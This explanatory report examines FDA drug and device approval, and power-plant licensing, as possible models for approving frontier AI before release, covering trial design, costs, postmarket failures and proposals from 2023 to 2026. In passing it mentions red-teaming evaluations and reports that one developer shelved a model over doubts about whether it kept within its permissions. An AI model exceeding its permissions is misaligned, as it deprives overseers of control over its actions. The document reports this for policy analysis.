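# Drug, medical-device and power-plant safety rules as models for regulating general-purpose AI

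## What approval before sale means, and why it is proposed for AI

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a risky product and may not move to the next stage, usually sale, until a regulator has seen the results and agreed. The best-known such regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether companies may sell new drugs and the highest-risk medical devices in the United States. Dozens of other national and regional agencies do the same work. Power plants are under a related kind of control. A company needs permits before it starts building a natural gas plant, and it has to meet engineering codes while it builds, starts and runs the plant.

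Since 2023, some researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed similar approval rules for the most capable AI systems. Most have had drug regulation in mind, and at least one influential paper also mentioned power plants.

### A test joined to a veto

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, at Harvard, thought this debate had relied mostly on vague metaphors. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) therefore sets out what the FDA model consists of. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step in full, in part or not at all.

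Approval before sale combines required testing with a veto, but many rules include only one of these. A city that caps the number of taxi licences can refuse applicants without testing anything, and a law can make firms test their products and file the results without giving anyone the power to act on them. When a regulator has both powers, each strengthens the other. The regulator needs particular results before it can decide, so it can tell firms how to run the tests, and firms comply because they cannot sell without the decision. They also test more than they would choose to, since the regulator's standard for launching a product is probably higher than their own. Most of the system's cost comes from these tests rather than from the agency's decision.

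Drug companies also apply for approval repeatedly. They earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. A good reputation with the regulator can raise the odds of approval and shorten the wait. AI companies release new models often, so they would also apply repeatedly, and this incentive seems likely to work for them too.

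"Premarket" refers to everything before the approval decision, and "postmarket" to everything after it. The regulator keeps considerable power after approval. The FDA can ask for further studies, require a new warning on the label, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects and take a drug off the market.

Governments have other tools, which often get mixed up with approval:

| Form of control | What it demands | Everyday example |
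|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner or maker tells an authority that the thing exists | A driver registers a car and gets a number plate |
| Disclosure | The firm publishes or reports certain facts | A food company prints the ingredients and calories on the packet |
| Conformity assessment | The maker, or an outside body, checks that the product meets set requirements | A toy maker checks a toy against European safety rules and puts the CE mark on it |
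| Liability | The firm pays for harm after the harm has happened | A customer slips on a shop's wet floor and sues |
| Approval | The firm tests, then waits for the regulator to judge the results | A drug company may not sell a new heart drug until the FDA has reviewed the trials |

Conformity assessment is the closest to approval, because the check takes place before sale. It differs in who decides, since the toy maker can usually do so alone. The difference is smaller where the law requires the maker to go to an outside body that can refuse a certificate, as European law does for high-risk medical devices.

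Carpenter and Ezell point to two uses of these lighter tools on AI. The European Union's AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems in high-risk uses. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. This was a disclosure requirement, so no official had to review the results and approve a model before its release.

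Carpenter and Ezell note that in many fields approval exists alongside self-regulation, a legal duty of care or the threat of lawsuits. A drug maker, for example, needs the FDA's permission, prints a label, reports side effects and can still be sued. Opponents of approval often argue that the other tools would be enough on their own. Perhaps they would, but a good argument for those tools is not by itself an argument against approval.

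### The life of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many products, such as chatbots and software agents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer is the company that trains the model, rather than the firms that build products on it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) follows such a model from training to the changes people make after release. The white paper's 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and computer code through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. This fairly simple process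 produces a surprisingly broad range of abilities. Training the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished model cost vastly less. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones.

Developers do not know in advance exactly what a model will be able to do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as they add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give a kind of arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether the jumps are real.

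Developers run pre-release evaluations, which test a model's abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others look at control, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. In red teaming, testers attack the model to see what harmful output they can get out of it. Testing everything is close to impossible because people might set the model so many different tasks.

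Well before release, the developer's staff may use the model in their work, and paid outsiders may try it. Some models never go on general sale because the developer uses them to make something else to sell. An unreleased model can still have serious effects or be stolen.

A developer can release a model as a chatbot, or sell access through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it. Either way, the model stays on computers that the developer controls. The developer can also publish the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can then copy, run and change it, and nobody can recall the copies. Parameters sometimes leak without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms.

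People keep changing AI models after release, whereas a tablet sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule that was tested in the trial. Customers fine-tune models by training them a little more on their own data. Engineers connect them to search engines and calculators. Users find better ways to phrase requests, such as telling a model to think through a problem step by step, which improved results considerably. People also discover faults after release. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that one odd string of letters made it malfunction in a way that nobody had documented.

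### How drugs and power plants entered the debate

The comparison with drugs is older than ChatGPT. Carpenter and Ezell cite a 2016 proposal by the lawyer Andrew Tutt for an FDA-like body. The comparison reached a much wider audience on 16 May 2023, at a US Senate hearing on AI. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. Marcus wanted a new federal agency that could review systems before release, check how they performed in the real world and recall flawed ones. According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*, when Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment". He also told Congress that such a regime should balance risks against benefits.

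*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, considers requiring a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. In a short passage, it notes that licences and similar permissions are common in high-risk industries such as air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Firms in these industries generally have to get permission first, report regularly to the government and follow rules that make the activity safer. For power generation, the paper cites the California Energy Commission's "Power Plant Licensing".

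Power generation is only one item in that list, which is a thin basis for a comparison, but the paper also contains a better reason to look at power plants. Anderljung and colleagues argue that permission to release a model may come too late, so they look for industries in which a firm needs approval during development, especially where development takes a lot of capital. Their examples are experimental aircraft and dangerous biological agents. A gas plant also fits the capital criterion very well, because its owner has to get permits before starting construction. Even so, the paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that it could have been an excessive burden on the models of 2023. The American public seemed more receptive to approval in advance. The paper cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported FDA-like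 advance approval of certain AI systems, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined the FDA in much more detail. The institute, a London research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It concluded that the models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It recommended requiring approval before a model goes on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer, and a second approval for products that use the model in critical or high-risk areas. Regulators would also receive advance notice of large training runs. The institute warned that compliance could be so expensive that it favours the large companies already in the business, and that a regulator that depends on those companies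 for expertise may come under their influence.

Two more studies followed in 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published one on what AI policy could learn from the FDA. In the other, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for approval regulation, such as a clearly defined product and reliable tests, might not yet exist for AI, though better tests and experience with lighter rules could create them.

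On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a possible executive order that would require future AI systems to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before developers release them, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The concern was that models like Anthropic's Mythos could help attackers break into business and government networks. Hassett's wording describes a stricter standard than the FDA's. The agency weighs benefits against risks, as Marcus had proposed for AI, and approves drugs with serious side effects when the disease is bad enough.

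The draft order, however, included a clause that forbade anyone to read it as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance, Tech Policy Press reported. President Trump cancelled even this version an hour before he was due to sign it, saying it might slow innovation, according to the same report. The frontier AI order that the White House did issue also did not create a formal approval regime, although a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) thought it might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice.

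*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models. The power to block is one half of approval regulation. Such a bill would amount to full approval regulation only if it also required developers to test their models and the regulator to base its decision on the results.

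The best-known advocate is now Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. He called for an FDA-style approval system on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October, and the magazine Entrepreneur reported it two days later in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 gives his argument at more length in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton points out that a company cannot simply invent a drug and sell it. It must first convince the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and roughly a billion dollars, and he thinks AI should face at least that requirement. OpenAI had recently shelved a new model because of doubts about whether it followed instructions and kept within its permissions. Hinton said his guess was that only a year or two remained before things got much worse.

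Hinton came to favor the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese report on the interview. The briefing left him slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he added that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI. The idea appeals to him because it would shift the burden of proof to developers. They now tend to release a model and deal with problems as they appear. Under his proposal, they would first have to show that the model was safe, and someone independent would check.

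The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal by Hamza Chaudhry dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

The main objection is that the FDA judges a product in a narrow setting, as the Ada Lovelace Institute concedes, while a general-purpose model has no short list of uses to test. Drug reviewers also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can count them in large trials, but Carpenter and Ezell find no well-established indicators of the catastrophic harms people fear from AI.

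### The decisions a designer has to take

Anyone turning the proposal into law would have to settle the following matters, roughly in this order, because early choices limit later ones.

1. What needs approval: the model, each product that uses it, or the company that trains it. A rule that covers only finished products cannot reach a model that the developer keeps for its own use.
2. When the developer needs permission: before training, before its staff start using the model, or before release.
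3. Which tests the developer must run, and what they can show. Before training there is no finished model to test, so an early decision has to rest on other evidence, such as plans and security measures.
4. Where to set the pass mark, meaning the level of evidence or risk at which the regulator says yes.
5. How to watch a model after release, and how to withdraw it if the decision turns out to be wrong. Open-weight models make withdrawal especially hard.
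6. Who examines the evidence, who pays for the work, and how far the courts will let the regulator go.

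## How a new drug is tested and approved

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. Congress changed that after a mass poisoning. In 1962, after a second disaster, it also required proof that a drug works. The FDA's current procedure grew out of those two laws.

### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug doctors already used against strep infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, recounts that the company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and smell of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and sent out 633 crates. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory examined it. The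 FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died. The agency could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

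Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. When an American firm applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the FDA's 60-day review period each time. She was still asking when reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. The firm had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17.

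The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to review an application, required its approval before a drug could be sold, and made companies notify the FDA before testing a drug on people. They also required evidence that the drug works. Senators had pressed for this requirement for years, and the thalidomide disaster gave them the votes to pass it, even though thalidomide worked well enough as a sedative.

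### From the laboratory to Phase 3

A company developing a pill to prevent heart attacks first studies the compound in the laboratory and then in animals, usually of more than one species, to find out what it does in the body and at what dose it becomes toxic. The company then files an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trials.

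The FDA has 30 days to review the application. According to *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research, the agency can order a "clinical hold" if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, if the investigators lack qualifications, if the material given to volunteers is misleading, or if the application leaves out too much about the risks. Holds are rare. If 30 days pass without one and an independent ethics board also agrees, the company may begin the trial. The 1938 act similarly allowed sales of a drug to begin if the FDA did not object.

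Human testing then goes through three phases, each exposing more people than the last. The numbers below are the FDA's.

| Phase | People | Usual length | What the company wants to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, mostly healthy volunteers | Several months | How much of the drug the body tolerates, and its immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects in patients, the right dose, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
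| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and which less common harms it causes | 25 to 30% |

Phase 1 trials usually enroll healthy people, but cancer drugs are often too toxic to test on them. Phase 2 trials are too small to show whether most drugs work, and companies use them largely to design Phase 3. The FDA offers advice on that design at several points. Companies may ignore the advice, but they know the FDA will judge the results.

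### Time, money and failure

Multiplying the FDA's three percentages suggests that about 6 percent of drugs entering Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Other estimates run higher. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that 7.9 percent of those entering Phase 1 won approval, after an average of ten and a half years. Its Phase 3 pass rate, about 58 percent, was much higher than the FDA's. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, put overall success at about 12 percent for drugs that large companies had developed themselves.

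Estimates of cost differ more. DiMasi and colleagues estimated $2.6 billion per approved drug, in 2013 dollars, from ten companies' confidential figures on 106 drugs. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public accounts, which were available for 63 drugs, mostly from smaller firms, and found a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion. A 2025 RAND analysis of 38 drugs, summarised by the software firm IntuitionLabs, found a median of $708 million. Geoffrey Hinton's "roughly a billion dollars" is within this range.

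Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary mostly because of three choices. The first is whether to include failed candidates. A company has to pay for its failures out of its successes, so a researcher who adds the cost of nine failed candidates to that of one approved drug gets a far higher figure than one who counts only the approved drug. The second is whether to include the return that money spent ten years before the first sale could have earned elsewhere. That lost return makes up almost half of DiMasi's total, of which $1.4 billion was actual spending. The third is whether to report the mean or the median, since a few very expensive drugs pull the mean far above the median. RAND's median for direct spending on the approved drug alone was about $150 million, less than a quarter of its adjusted figure.

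Regulation does not account for all of this cost. Companies would run some trials even if no law required them, because doctors and insurers also want evidence. Companies also lose a great deal of money when a drug fails Phase 3 because it does not work, and the regulator does not cause that failure.

### Why randomised trials carry the decision

The law allows approval only if there is "substantial evidence" that the drug works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, sets out the legal definition. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to conclude fairly that the drug will have the effect its label claims when used as the label describes.

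What a company must test a drug for depends on the drug's intended use, which is the purpose for which the company offers it. A company offering a pill to prevent heart attacks has to show that the pill does so in the patients named on the label, but does not have to find out what it does for migraine.

It is hard to show that a drug causes an effect because many patients recover without treatment, some feel better because they expect to, and doctors who believe in a drug tend to see improvement. All of this can also happen in a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment, so the difference between the groups is a better measure of the drug's effect. But if doctors chose who got the drug, they might give it to their healthier patients. Random assignment spreads such differences between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure. The remaining differences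 are due to chance, and statisticians can calculate their likely size. Blinding keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, so that their hopes for the drug don't bias the results.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how much a randomized comparison can matter. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. Researchers randomly assigned about 1,500 such patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A doctor in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, because some of these patients would have died without the drugs.

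The irregular heartbeats in that trial were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. The FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, which describes how a patient feels, functions or survives, but it accepts surrogates when good evidence shows that they predict the real benefit. It has accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for decades.

The FDA also expects the company to specify its main analysis in advance, since anyone who searches long enough through the results of a finished trial will find some group of patients who did well. Even a randomised trial can lose its value if many patients drop out, or if side effects reveal who is taking the drug. The benefit also has to be large enough to matter, because a huge trial can detect an effect too small for any patient to notice.

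### The application, the review and the label

If the Phase 3 results are good, the company files a New Drug Application, which contains the trial data, animal studies, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The FDA spends up to 60 days checking that the application is complete. It then aims to decide on a new kind of drug within ten months, or within six if the drug would be a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. Congress tied targets of this kind to the fees that companies have paid the agency since 1992. If the FDA misses a target, the company still cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

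Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists divide up the review. The FDA's statisticians often rerun the company's analyses from the individual patient data, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. In hard cases the agency asks a committee of outside experts to vote, but the vote isn't binding. The agency must decide both whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

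After a refusal, the company usually does more work on the drug. Sacks and colleagues (2014) followed 302 new drugs whose makers first applied for approval between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt and almost three quarters in the end. Companies that had to resubmit had often tested the wrong dose or chosen endpoints that did not show clearly whether the drug worked.

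A drug's label sets out the terms of its approval: who should take it, for what, at what dose and with what warnings. The company may advertise the drug only for the uses on the label, but doctors may prescribe it for other uses. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21 percent of prescriptions for common drugs in American doctors' offices were for uses the FDA had not approved, and that most of those uses had little or no scientific support. Regulating a product by its intended use therefore fails to prevent other uses even in medicine, where a professional controls access to the product.

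### Fewer trials and faster reviews, 2025 and 2026

For decades the FDA generally read "substantial evidence" as two adequate and well-controlled trials. Congress said in 1997 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence could be enough, and the FDA increasingly accepted one. More than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 were approved on the basis of a single pivotal trial, the kind designed to support approval, according to the trade news site BioPharma Dive. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies per drug had been one since 2017.

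In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made this the stated rule. They announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally ask for one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results in a related disease. They estimated that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and expected the change to bring drugs to market sooner.

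At the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but say that it matters mainly when companies test substances with little promise, whereas modern drug makers usually know a good deal about how a drug works before the last trial.

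A second trial gives more protection when fewer of the drugs being tested work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials and 100 of them work. If a trial passes 90 percent of effective drugs and 2.5 percent of ineffective ones, requiring one trial lets through 90 effective drugs and 22 or 23 ineffective ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs are ineffective. Requiring two trials lets through 81 effective drugs and, on average, fewer than one ineffective one. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, one trial passes 450 effective drugs and about a dozen ineffective ones, which make up less than 3 percent of those approved.

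If the trade group is right that some 58 percent of drugs get through Phase 3, the second picture may be roughly accurate on average. But it doesn't fit Alzheimer's disease, where nearly every candidate has failed. The FDA acknowledges in its draft guidance that when scientists understand a disease poorly, relying on a single trial at the usual threshold may let too many ineffective drugs through, so the agency may set a stricter threshold. Prasad and Makary also say they would still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or its benefit rests on a surrogate endpoint.

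A better argument for requiring one trial instead of two is based on trial quality. If the control group gets an outdated treatment, a second trial with the same flaw proves little. Reviewers with only one trial to read can examine it more closely, though it is hard to know in advance whether they would.

In its June draft guidance, the FDA asks for either a highly persuasive single trial or strong confirmatory evidence from elsewhere. In the accompanying notice, the FDA dropped its earlier description of one trial as equivalent to two because it had caused confusion, and stressed that a company relying on one trial must always supplement it. The guidance would not be binding even when final.

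Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had made and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The objection turned out to have some merit. By July the agency was telling Congress that certain other announcements its leaders had made in journal articles were not FDA policy, according to Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee (DeGette, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). She said researchers had been unable to tell what the official policy was.

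Makary's attempt at faster reviews has fared worse. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which he started in 2025, promised decisions in one to two months for drugs that fitted the administration's priorities. DeGette complained that it had no criteria set in advance. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency awarded 22 vouchers, none of them after Makary resigned in May 2026. McGovern (2026) noted in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the health department still described the pilot as ongoing. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency also appears to have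 paused publishing its drug rejection letters.

In September the FDA also launched a pilot that pairs drug makers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner (Wu 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In October it announced a plan to review drugs for rare diseases more flexibly. But its leadership keeps changing. Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner will take over (Bascom and Cooper 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). DeGette says the agency also lost 3,500 jobs in 2025.

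### Accelerated approval

A patient with a fatal disease may die before a trial that measures survival is finished. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The agency still requires substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate. The company sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do better. The first drugs approved this way were for AIDS, and today most are for cancer.

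Approving a drug because it improves an indirect measure of health sometimes works very well. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Death rates from the disease later fell enough for the drug's effect to be visible in national cancer statistics.

Accelerated approval goes wrong when the confirmatory trial is slow or its result is disappointing. The FDA approved Makena this way in 2011 because one trial suggested that it reduced premature births, which the agency took as a sign that it would improve babies' health. In 2019, the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that it neither reduced premature births nor improved babies' health. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, though it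 probably did nothing for the pregnant women who were injected with it.

A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might lead to its withdrawal, and patients may not want to join a trial if they can get the drug from a pharmacy. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 cancer uses that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43 percent. The FDA had still converted 63 percent to regular approval, some based on another surrogate measure. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and gives it a quicker procedure for withdrawal.

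### Side-effect reports and the case of Vioxx

Even a well-run Phase 3 trial misses rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26 percent chance of including a single case. Trials also tend to leave out the very old, the pregnant and people with several diseases, and few last as long as patients will take the drug.

The FDA can require further studies as a condition of approval, and companies promise others, but they do not always complete them promptly. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) covers more than 600 studies that companies owed on drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, a fifth had not started and only a little over half were finished.

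The agency also collects reports of side effects. A company must pass on any report of a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, while doctors and patients report only if they choose to. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported. The reports seldom prove that the drug caused the reaction, and they do not show how many people took the drug without one.

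Such a system is good at detecting unusual events. If a few young people on a new drug suffer liver failure, which is otherwise rare, someone will suspect the drug. The system is much worse at detecting an increase in something common, such as heart attacks in older people, and that was the problem with Vioxx.

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller for arthritis that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Bombardier and colleagues (2000) compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but 0.4 percent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether that was true or Vioxx had caused the extra heart attacks. At the time, the FDA had to negotiate label changes with the manufacturer,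 and Vioxx's label carried no heart warning until April 2002.

Evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes came from a trial Merck ran to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Merck gave 2,586 patients either Vioxx or a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck took the drug off the market on 30 September 2004, by which time about 20 million Americans had used it. Graham, who worked at the FDA, and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

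Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. Most withdrawals still happen as this one did, because the company agrees to stop selling the drug. If the company refuses, the FDA must offer it a hearing, which partly explains why Makena stayed on the market so long. But once a drug is withdrawn, pharmacies return their stock and patients soon run out of tablets.

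### Did the 1962 law do more harm than good?

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effects of the 1962 drug amendments. He found that the number of new chemical compounds reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. A model he fitted to the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted no such fall, so he attributed the whole difference to the law. He also found little sign that the share of useless drugs had fallen. He estimated that consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

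His method has a serious weakness because it compares only the periods before and after the law. His estimate of the law's effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that happened around 1962, such as the thalidomide scare and a possible shortage of easy discoveries. To address this, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had no comparable law on effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So regulation probably did make new drugs much more expensive, perhaps doubling their cost, but a large part of the decline would have happened anyway.

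Other critics, beginning with McGuire, Nelson and Spavins in 1975, disputed how Peltzman had measured what patients gain from a drug. He relied heavily on sales, which are a good guide only if doctors can tell which drugs work, and there is strong evidence that they could not. The 1962 law also made the FDA review the drugs that had come on the market since 1938 on proof of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had judged more than 3,400 products and found about 1,050 of them ineffective, though doctors had been prescribing them for years.

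Neither side can count the bad drugs that companies never developed because they knew the FDA would refuse them. Peltzman's figures show a fall in new drugs, but not how many of the missing drugs would have worked.

### Drug lag, deadlines and late discoveries

A related complaint was that Americans waited longer than others for drugs that did exist. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain for 1962 to 1971 and called the difference the "drug lag". The number of new drugs available only in Britain was nearly four times the number available only in the United States. American heart patients got several useful drugs years late, but the delay also spared them practolol, a heart drug that British doctors used from 1970 until they discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen.

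The FDA once lagged behind European regulators in approving drugs, but that lag has since reversed. Downing and colleagues (2012), in *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*, compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 at its European counterpart. The FDA was first to approve 64 percent of the drugs that both agencies approved. A shortage of reviewers had evidently caused much of the earlier delay, which shrank once company fees paid for more reviewers.

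The deadlines that came with the fees may have made approved drugs less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had about five and a half times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff found errors in the data and said that the agency's own records did not support the result. A fuller analysis by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Neither study was randomized, so it is possible that the difficult cases took longest to review and would have caused problems whenever the FDA approved them.

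*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) found the same pattern in a broader study, which followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. The FDA or the maker took serious safety action on 71 of them, or 32 percent. These actions comprised three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 public safety notices. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Problems were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, and nearly twice as frequent for those the FDA approved close to a deadline. Drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, which suggests that a quick review is not dangerous in itself. Some applications are probably easier to judge.

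## How medical devices are cleared, approved and updated

Until 1976, American companies could sell most medical devices without the FDA's permission. Congress changed this after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device used by more than two million American women, caused serious infections and some deaths. The 1962 drug law had required trials for every drug, but medical devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers, so Congress sorted them by risk and required full approval only for the most dangerous ones.

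A maker first has to work out whether its product is a medical device, which depends on the intended use. A wristband for counting steps is not a medical device, but it becomes one if the maker offers it for detecting an irregular heartbeat.

### Three classes and four routes to market

A medical device's FDA class largely determines its route to market. Class I covers low-risk devices such as bandages. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, and the FDA can set special requirements for them, for instance a performance test. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could do great harm if they failed, such as heart valves.

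| Route | Typical device | Evidence before sale | Time for review | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Bandage, tongue depressor | None, though the maker must register and usually follow manufacturing rules | None | 67% |
| 510(k) clearance | Infusion pump, most hip implants | Comparison with an older device, mostly through laboratory tests | Target of 90 days, usually four to six months in all | 31% |
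| De Novo classification | The first app of its kind to detect an irregular heartbeat | Laboratory tests and usually some data from patients | Target of 150 days, often close to a year in all | Under 1% |
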